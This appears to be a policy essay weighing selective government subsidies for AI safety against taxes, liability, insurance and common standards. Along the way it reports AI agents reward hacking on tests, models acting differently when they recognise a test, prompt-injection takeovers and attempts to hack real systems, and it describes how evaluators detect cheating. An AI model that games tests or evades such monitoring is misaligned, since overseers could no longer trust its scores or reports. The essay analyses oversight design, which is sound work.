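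None of these programmes pays the developer of a frontier model for making it safer, although smaller schemes elsewhere may do so. The American testing agreements come closest to providing a condition for such a payment, because they already give government testers access to unreleased models. But a developer currently loses no subsidy if those tests go badly. If 70 million dollars depended on the results, it would have a strong reason to prepare its models to pass the tests rather than to reduce the danger the tests are meant to detect.

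## Measuring safety well enough to pay for it

The fourth premise of the case for selective subsidies is that outsiders can verify safety well enough for a payment to depend on it. Ghandour and Straume's schools needed no such check, because parents could see quality for themselves.

A government can pay a developer for inputs, for procedures or for outcomes, and each choice leaves something out.

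| Payment depends on | Example | What an outsider can check | What the payment misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Spending on safety researchers | Payrolls, invoices and computing records | Whether the work makes any model safer |
| Procedures | An audit before each release | Whether the audit took place | How hard the auditor looked, and what the developer did about the findings |
| Outcomes | How often a model misbehaves | Results on chosen tests, and incidents that come to light | Untested behaviour, hidden incidents and rare disasters |

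Tax credits pay for inputs, while milestone prizes pay for outcomes. Rehse and colleagues, who propose such prizes, consider an imperfect measure good enough if developers would find it hard to game. A count of forbidden keywords, for example, would be too easy to game, because a model could avoid the words and still give dangerous advice. Rehse and colleagues also point out that imperfect measures of performance were good enough for AI investors.

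But those investors had a second check, because customers would soon stop paying for a model that scored well but worked badly. No similarly quick check exists for a safeguard that fails once in ten years.

### Relabelled research in China

A firm can relabel its spending, even though spending looks like the easiest thing to verify. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that lowered a company's tax rate if its research spending reached a set share of sales. From 2008 a qualifying company paid 15 per cent on its profits instead of 25. The threshold was 3 per cent of sales for large firms, 4 per cent for medium-sized ones and 6 per cent for small ones.

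Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, taxable profits of 100 million and research spending of 29 million. If it reports another 1 million in research spending, its tax bill falls by 10 million.

Tax records show that firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, not those for other sizes. Among firms close enough to their threshold to respond, the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25 per cent for large firms, 17 per cent for medium-sized ones and 10 per cent for small ones. But other administrative expenses, such as travel and office equipment, fell abruptly at the same thresholds. For large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

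From these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 per cent of all the research that participating firms reported. The share ranged from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018) gives an earlier estimate that relabelling made up about 30 per cent of the increase in reported research. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 per cent at the median participating firm.

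The firms probably moved real expenses into another category rather than inventing new ones. China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from a company's business partners, which makes a purchase much harder to fake than to recategorize. An AI developer might find recategorizing even easier, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions precisely, can make the model both safer and more useful to customers.

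More generous schemes lead to more relabelling. In the simulations, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent with the threshold at 6 per cent of sales raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

They find that when firms often relabel other spending as research, a programme with a threshold can buy more research for the money than an ordinary tax credit open to everyone. The authorities have fewer firms to audit and can look at each more closely. When relabelling is rare, the ordinary credit does better. A government that subsidised only one or two AI developers could afford to keep inspectors in their offices.

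### When payment draws effort away from untested hazards

Paying for results avoids arguments about accounting categories, but it can lead people to neglect work that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced this problem with the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of that policy feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

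Suppose Alder's safety staff can work on a hazard that the government tests, such as help with biological weapons, or on one that nobody can yet test well, such as a model's willingness to deceive its supervisors. If measurement error is not a concern, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best payment per unit of tested safety comes to

*payment* = *V*ₜ − *d* × *V*ᵤ

Here *V*ₜ is what one more unit of tested safety is worth to outsiders, *V*ᵤ is what one more unit of untested safety is worth to them, and *d* is how much untested safety Alder gives up for each extra unit of tested safety.

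Let *V*ₜ be 10 million dollars and *V*ᵤ 12 million. If the two kinds of work don't compete, the government should pay the full 10 million per unit. If each unit of tested safety displaces half a unit of untested safety, the right payment falls to 4 million. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives minus 2 million, so any reward for test results does harm. The two kinds of work can also help each other. For example, a tool for inspecting a model's internal workings might serve both. If each unit of tested safety added a quarter of a unit of untested safety, the right payment would be 13 million.

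Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a contractor who can shift attention freely between two tasks. If the job is worthless without the task that nobody can measure, the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A bonus would lead the builder to hurry and take less care. Commercial construction contracts often include these bonuses, because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

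The fixed fee works only because the builder takes some care without a bonus. That assumption is less secure for an AI developer. Alder bears a quarter of the harm its models cause, so it has some reason to work on untested hazards, but a fixed payment would not strengthen that reason.

Their theory suggests two ways around the problem. The first is to restrict whatever competes with a task that cannot be rewarded, which is why employers limit outside work most strictly for staff whose performance is hard to measure. A government could likewise cap the computing power that a subsidised developer uses for capability, since computing power is easier to measure than safety. The second is to split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. The government could then pay developers by results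 on tested hazards and give fixed grants to separate institutes for research on hazards that have no good test. Alder would still have to exercise caution itself while training its next model, because an institute cannot do that for it.

### What tests could show in late 2026

Testers can already detect large differences between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

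A dozen runs would usually be enough to tell the best of these models from the worst, but a tester would need about 4,400 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 4.1 per cent from one of 3 per cent. A government should therefore expect disputes whenever a developer scores close to the threshold for payment.

Even the lowest rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8 per cent, agents would cheat 8,000 times in a million such opportunities.

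The ranking also depends on the test. Gray Swan measured how often an attacker could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it was reading. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Google would do well under a subsidy tied to this test but badly under one tied to cheating, at least for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

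Another measure is the cost of defeating a model's safeguards against helping with weapons and cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement by a research nonprofit, reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. A dollar figure is convenient for a payment rule. However, FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, so a model that passes is not necessarily secure. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already know how to stop.

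Tests of this sort need considerable human judgement. When the nonprofit evaluator METR looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model, it began by checking suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it found many more cases when it read every run in the affected groups of tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On other tasks, METR had a second AI model flag suspicious runs. Both methods produced many false alarms.

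False alarms matter more when a model rarely cheats. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the honest runs. The detector would flag 18 cheating runs and 98 honest ones, so about five in six accusations would be wrong. A developer about to lose 70 million dollars would contest every accusation.

A more basic difficulty is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A payment tied to test scores might therefore improve behaviour in tests but do little to improve it elsewhere, even if the developer didn't intend this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writes that models increasingly cheat on tests. Records of how models behave in ordinary use would give a government better evidence, but only the developer holds them.

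### Who would do the checking

By autumn 2026 a few outside assessors had begun to work inside AI companies. A September blog post, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, describes Anthropic's plan to bring in METR to review incidents in which its models had tried to hack real systems. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

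OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements provide much of what a conditional subsidy would need. An assessor with inside access can see whether a developer ran the monitoring it promised, how its staff responded to warnings, and whether a model behaves as well in daily use as in tests.

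The limits on publication matter more once money is at stake. If Birch thought Alder didn't deserve its subsidy, Birch could not check using a redacted report. The agency that pays would have to see the full version, and so would whoever hears appeals. Publication could also be delayed until after the payment date, and a developer that helps set the report's scope can leave out its weakest area. A government could deal with all of these problems by making full access a condition of the subsidy.

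Inside access at a subsidised developer also doesn't cover its rivals, and whether a selective subsidy lowers total risk depends on how they respond. Public tests can assess an unsubsidised rival's released models, but not the models it uses internally or the care it takes in training.

Another concern is that assessors may earn money from the developers they assess. Gray Swan (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its services, and Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* adds Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance. Forbes also reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An OpenAI model did best on Gray Swan's cheating test, but models from two other customers, Google and xAI, did very badly, so the results don't suggest that Gray Swan favors its customers. The company says it funds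 its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Still, if a government let developers choose and pay their own assessors, every assessor would have a reason to be lenient.

### How to pay an auditor

Paying auditors from public funds removes that reason but does not guarantee good audits. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled private regulators and found that paying them for each unsafe developer they catch can make their checks lax. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), applies the same reasoning to auditors.

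Auditors in the model choose to be thorough or lax. A thorough auditor spends 1 unit more than it earns from its clients, while a lax one breaks even and detects nothing. The government cannot observe this choice, but AI companies see it before they decide how careful to be. In the cases that matter most, a company develops safely under a thorough auditor and unsafely under a lax one.

The table shows what an auditor earns in those cases when the government's payment is 1.2 units.

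| Payment rule | Thorough auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Flat payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn if the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment gives lax and thorough auditors the same amount, so being lax still pays more. The bounty also fails, because a thorough auditor deters its clients from misbehaving and then has no violations to find. Over time auditors stop investing in better methods, and companies go back to skimping on safety. A bounty also tempts auditors to exaggerate what they find.

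Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. A thorough auditor then earns more than a lax one as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. A much larger payment keeps more auditors thorough, but some of them will then slow down companies whose work carries little risk. The researchers consider this a small concern if AI could seriously harm outsiders.

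The rule depends on the government learning what the auditors missed. In the published model, it always does. If it discovers only a fraction *m* of the failures, a lax auditor keeps its payments for the rest, so the payment has to exceed 1/*m* units, which is 2 units if the government discovers half of the failures and 10 if it discovers one in ten. Good auditors would therefore be very expensive for an agency that cannot monitor AI incidents.

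A similar problem could arise with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer outsiders for finding flaws in their systems. Bounties work well partly because a company loses little when somebody reports a flaw. If each report put a $70 million subsidy at risk, Alder might prefer fewer reports.

### Disasters too rare to count

Disasters are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare for the government to base payments on how often they happen. Suppose Alder's chance of causing a disaster is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, and the government considers the two equally likely. After five years without a disaster, it should still think there is a 49 per cent chance that the higher figure is correct. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent, it would need about 300 years without a disaster, and by then Alder would have long since replaced the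 models that the record covered.

Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, happen often enough for a government to count them. To discourage developers from hiding them, the government could use a rule like the one for auditors. A developer would keep its payment if it reported an incident promptly, and lose the payment if somebody else uncovered the incident first.

A government could also put each year's subsidy in a separate account and release it after five years if no serious failure had come to light. If a disaster bankrupted the developer, its creditors could not take the money. But the delay makes the subsidy worth less to the developer. At 5 per cent interest, it would need to receive 89 million dollars in five years to match 70 million today. A young company that has to promise its investors 15 per cent a year would need 141 million. China's research programme used a cheaper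 form of delay, requiring firms to have met its criteria for the previous three years.

Clawback is another word for the recapture that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose for tax credits. It gives a developer a reason to take a precaution only if

*cost of precaution* < *fall in the chance of failure* × *sum at stake* × *chance of detection*

Suppose a precaution costs Alder 10 million dollars a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious break-in from 40 to 20 per cent. If investigators always trace break-ins to their source, having 50 million dollars at stake, less than one year's subsidy, is enough to make the precaution worth its cost to Alder. Now suppose a precaution with the same cost cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 to 0.1 per cent. Alder would need to have 1.1 billion dollars at stake, or almost 16 years of subsidy. If investigators could trace only half of such disasters to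 the developer responsible, that sum would double to 2.2 billion.

Clawback can therefore discourage fairly common failures, but it is too weak to make a developer guard against rare ones. For rare failures, a government would have to pay directly for the precaution and rely on an assessor inside the company to confirm that it is in place.

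## Subsidies compared with taxes, liability and common rules

The last premise of the case for selective subsidies is that paying developers for safety works better than alternatives such as fines. An assessor who can show whether a developer has earned a subsidy could usually also show whether it deserves a fine.

| Instrument | Who has a reason to be safer | Entry and pace | Public cost | What the state must know |
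|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective subsidy | The recipient, and rivals only through competition | Keeps the recipient in the race and may speed it up | The payment and the checks | Whom to pay, how much, and whether safety improved |
| Tax or fine | Every developer it reaches | Discourages entry | Enforcement, partly offset by revenue | How much harm or danger each developer causes |
| Liability | Developers that victims can identify and that can afford to pay | Discourages entry, except by firms with little to lose | Courts | Who caused the harm, once it has happened |
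| Minimum standard | Every developer below the standard | Raises the cost of entry but may leave speed free | Inspections | Which standard is worth its cost, and who falls short |

### The same incentive, but more firms

Baumol and Oates (1988) compare paying polluters with charging them in *Taxes versus subsidies*, a chapter of their textbook on environmental policy. Paying can work as well as charging for a firm that is already in business, but it can also attract new firms and so raise total emissions, as Kohn explains in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*.

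Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar each have models that cause ten serious incidents a year. Each company could prevent two of its incidents for 3 million dollars apiece, but preventing any of the other eight would cost more than 5 million. The government can either charge a company 5 million for every incident or pay it 5 million for every incident below ten. In both cases each company prevents two.

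| | No policy | Tax | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per company | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Change in a company's yearly profit (million dollars) | 0 | −46 | +4 |

Suppose a fourth company would lose 2 million dollars a year if it entered this market without any policy. The subsidy turns that loss into a profit of 2 million, so the company enters. The four companies cause eight incidents each, or 32 in all, compared with 30 before the subsidy, even though every company has become more careful.

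Kohn credits Baumol and Oates with first recognising this possibility, but it is not inevitable. If each company could cheaply prevent three incidents, four companies would cause only 28. Entry can also raise the price of a scarce input, which limits how many companies enter. Kohn's example is managers, and in AI, chips and skilled researchers could be such inputs.

A new AI developer may add more danger than a new polluter does, because it can also lead other developers to move faster. In the hypothetical race to AGI, adding a third firm raised the chance of catastrophe from 21.6 to 25 per cent. Gan likewise finds that each developer has a stronger reason to race when there are more of them, even if the total danger at a given speed stays the same.

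This objection applies mainly to subsidies that any developer can claim. A newcomer can't collect a payment reserved for Alder, so a selective subsidy attracts new firms only if they hope to be chosen later. But the subsidy can keep Alder in a race it would otherwise have left.

### When nobody can measure the harm

To tax a harm, the government has to measure that harm. Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, discuss cases in which this is hard. Farmers can clear forest without leaving a record, and companies can dump toxic waste at night. Governments can instead subsidise an activity that produces an invoice, such as legal waste disposal. But the subsidy makes production cheaper, so companies may produce more and create more waste.

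Fullerton and Mohr's solution is to combine the subsidy with a tax on output. In their deforestation model, subsidising labour and taxing the product grown on cleared land has exactly the same effect as taxing the clearing itself. In the waste model, the combination improves welfare about three times as much as the subsidy alone.

An AI version could combine a levy on computing power with a refund for safety. Suppose each developer buys 700 million dollars of computing power a year and pays a 10 per cent levy. A developer that passes the safety test gets its levy back, up to 70 million dollars. Passing the test is then worth 70 million dollars to each developer, at no net cost to the government apart from administration. A newcomer can't profit from the refund, and a developer that expands beyond 700 million dollars pays the levy on the excess. But the levy also makes extra computing power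 for safety more expensive.

### A rule that binds every developer

In the earlier payment example, Alder needed 70 million dollars a year to meet a safety standard, including 30 million for business lost to less careful rivals. If a law makes all three companies meet the standard, no business shifts between them, and meeting it costs each of them 40 million a year. Paying all three under separate contracts would cost the government 210 million a year, whereas under the law it would pay only for enforcement. Developers, their investors and their customers would bear the cost of meeting the standard.

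The penalty for breaking the law still has to exceed 70 million dollars, because if Birch and Cedar comply, Alder can save 40 million by cheating and take another 30 million in business from them. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 140 million.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to 2 million dollars a day, or 20 million for defying an emergency order. At the lower rate, a violation would have to last 35 days to cost Alder 70 million.

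A common standard for safety work may achieve little if developers remain free to speed up. In Gan's model, three developers who each had to devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety, instead of 5 per cent, would put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If a common rule also set the pace that is best for the three of them, the probability would fall to 4 per cent. The model probably exaggerates this difference, because its developers lose nothing by neglecting their customers. But the difference shows why a government has to decide whether a rule should cover safety work, speed or both.

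### How a weak standard can lower safety

A minimum standard can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a hospital or law firm, that adapts it. The developer invests first. The two then share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance.

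The table states their simplest example in dollars. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company $50,000, and adding *n* units costs a company *n*² thousand dollars.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $1.875 million | $1.875 million |
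| 40 for the finished product | 0 | 40 | 40 | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the finished product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The standard of 40 lets the developer stop spending on safety, even though the product already exceeds it, because the law now requires the specialist to make up the difference. Without the law, the specialist would add only 25 units whatever the developer did, so the developer would lose revenue by cutting back.

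Legally required safety standards can make both companies better off. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can rely on the other to do so unless the law requires it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for specialists backfires whenever costs follow this kind of formula and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without it. In their model, a standard that applies only to the developer doesn't backfire.

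Tsoy finds no such effect in a market with several competing specialists, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their leaving out competition and bargaining over fees. Bargaining is probably not the main reason, because Laufer and colleagues found the effect even when the two companies negotiated how to share revenue. The cost formula seems more important. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies bring total safety training up to the same level however little the supplier provides, so a standard below that level gives the supplier no new opportunity to cut back.

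Whether a weak standard would backfire in practice therefore depends on whether businesses already compensate for a less safe model. They may compensate for everyday errors, but a hospital can do little about a model that helps criminals or escapes its developer's control, so the standard for those dangers has to apply to the developer.

### Liability and insurance

Liability requires less knowledge in advance, since a court decides who was responsible after the harm happens. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace. If a chatbot helps a scammer take 20 dollars from each of a million people, few victims will sue, and even fewer will know which model the scammer used.

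Because a company can't lose more than it owns, liability may also do least to discourage small newcomers that take large risks.

Compulsory insurance could help because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, insurers don't care which of their customers wins a race. A company that insures both Alder and Birch loses money if either has an accident and gains nothing if Alder overtakes Birch, so it has no reason to let them neglect safety. The paper concludes that insurance can help to guarantee a minimum level of safety, especially against catastrophes, but not the best level. Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of assets would not reduce the advantage of being first.

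But an insurer can't lose more than it owns either, and none could pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19.

### Changing the prize

A government can also change what developers expect to win. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest in which a team that invests *x* succeeds with probability

*ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

where *y* is the rival's investment, *a* is the team's highest possible chance of success and *b* reflects how hard the research is. Each team wants the best chance of success that it can get without expecting to lose money. Only the strongest team then takes part, unless several are equally strong. Naudé and Dimitri therefore expected few serious competitors, and in 2018 they counted about half a dozen.

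Suppose the prize is 100 billion dollars, *a* is 0.4, *b* is equivalent to 10 billion, and one team is clearly the strongest. That team invests 30 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of success. The table shows how two of Naudé and Dimitri's proposals would change this.

| Policy | Investment (billion dollars) | Chance of achieving AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30% |
| Second prize of 20 billion for a less powerful system | 40 | 32% |
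| 50% tax on the main prize | 10 | 20% |
| 75% tax on the main prize | 0 | 0% |

(The team's highest possible chance of winning only the second prize is 50 per cent.)

Naudé and Dimitri favour second prizes because they expect higher investment to improve quality and keep weaker teams out. They acknowledge that such prizes also make AGI more likely, which makes public control more urgent. The formula does not direct the extra money to safety.

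The proposed tax would rise with the danger of the winning system, from zero for a perfectly "friendly" system to 100 per cent for the most dangerous. This would reward safety directly, but only if the government could measure friendliness, and a conditional subsidy faces the same problem. The tax would also come too late if the system caused a catastrophe.

Naudé and Dimitri's other main proposal is public procurement, in which a government would order an AI system with built-in safeguards, such as limits on its autonomy, and encourage developers to cooperate instead of racing. They describe this as essentially nationalising AGI, but it also resembles a selective conditional subsidy because the government chooses the supplier and pays for the safeguards it wants. They suggest combining procurement with a high tax on unfriendly systems, so that a developer could earn more by accepting the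 public contract than by racing alone.

### Fairness, favouritism and the law

Baumol and Oates compare a polluter asking for public money to a "holdup man" who wants his victims to pay for his reform. They think a factory has a better claim if it was built far from any town and houses later surrounded it, but that economists have made too much of such cases. The comparison fits AI developers even better, because their leaders were warning of catastrophe while they built the technology. Yet refusing to pay on principle can be expensive for the public. In the first example of a subsidy to Alder, a payment of 10 million dollars prevented 46 million dollars of harm, assuming that rivals did not respond.

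Favouritism is a more practical concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump pressed Nvidia's directors that month to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. A government that intervenes this closely in one company might also choose whom to subsidise for reasons other than safety. Common rules can be influenced too, because large developers may lobby for requirements that only they can afford to meet, but those developers would at least have to follow the rules themselves.

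Selective subsidies also face legal limits. European Union law generally forbids member states from giving aid that favours particular companies and distorts competition and trade between members. The European Commission can approve exceptions, including for research. A tax credit open to all developers is less likely to count as selective. The ban also does not cover prizes that the EU pays from its own budget.

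In the United States, antitrust law hinders voluntary agreements between developers more than it hinders subsidies. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and work on common standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But the regular meetings that developers promised in the White House accord may still raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on safety tests is easier to defend than one on prices or output. A law that sets the standard largely avoids the problem, because rivals don't have to agree among themselves.

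### What could pass in the United States

A subsidy may still be the best option if nothing stronger can become law. Kohn quotes Oates's remark that polluters will be "far more receptive" to help with their costs than to measures that make them pay. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, made a similar case for publicly funded safety research, arguing that it was cheap, could attract both parties on national security grounds, and did not depend on strong public support. He proposed funding research in general, not paying selected developers.

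The public has since come to care much more about AI. In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November's elections. This concern makes rules more popular and could make payments to rich AI companies less popular.

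In early December 2026, the main federal arrangement was still the voluntary White House accord. It calls for safety controls, audits and a board committee at each company to oversee the results. When AP asked in October how the White House would monitor the companies, it did not answer directly. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

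Several stronger measures were under discussion.

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident.
- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties in these areas, but one of its two sponsors has proposed overriding only weaker state laws.
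- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, so a mandate would need considerable Republican support unless he changed his mind.

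A tax credit has an easier route through the Senate than a safety standard because Congress can pass tax and spending measures by a special budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. It can't normally use that procedure for a safety standard. The president would still have to sign the credit, but he might find it easier to accept than a restriction.

Recent state bills suggest that mandates are difficult but not impossible to pass. A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California enacted its law on AI auditors in September. Nobody has shown that a selective subsidy for AI safety would be easier to pass.

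### Combining subsidies with rules

A government could pay for safety now and require it later. The accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

Suppose a law pays Alder 70 million dollars a year for three years to meet the standard, then requires all three companies to meet it. The payments total 210 million dollars, as much as paying all three companies for one year. During those three years, inspectors can improve their tests and learn what compliance costs. If Alder has to publish its methods, Birch and Cedar can prepare more cheaply.

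Alder may even come to support the requirement. Suppose most of its $60 million compliance cost went on building new systems, which cost only $15 million a year to run. Complying would still save Alder $20 million a year in accidents and lawsuits, so under a common rule it would gain $5 million a year. Without the rule, complying would also lose Alder $30 million a year in business to less careful rivals, so it would abandon the standard once the payments stopped.

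But Alder would gain even more if the payments never stopped. The law should therefore set the end date from the start, although a later Congress could still change it. Birch and Cedar, which receive nothing, have a reason to lobby for a delay.

A minimum standard can also be combined with a subsidy. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a modest discount for Alder could backfire because Birch fell behind and cut corners. A minimum standard would limit how far Birch could cut them, and the government would pay Alder only for safety above that minimum. The government would need to enforce the standard well, since a developer that is falling behind has the strongest reason to break it.

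Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest making stronger measures depend on what AI can do. The government would define in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed that point, incentives would encourage them to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Such a subsidy would cost little if the danger never appeared. The government would also need accurate information from inside every leading developer, which is why their recommendations begin with transparency.
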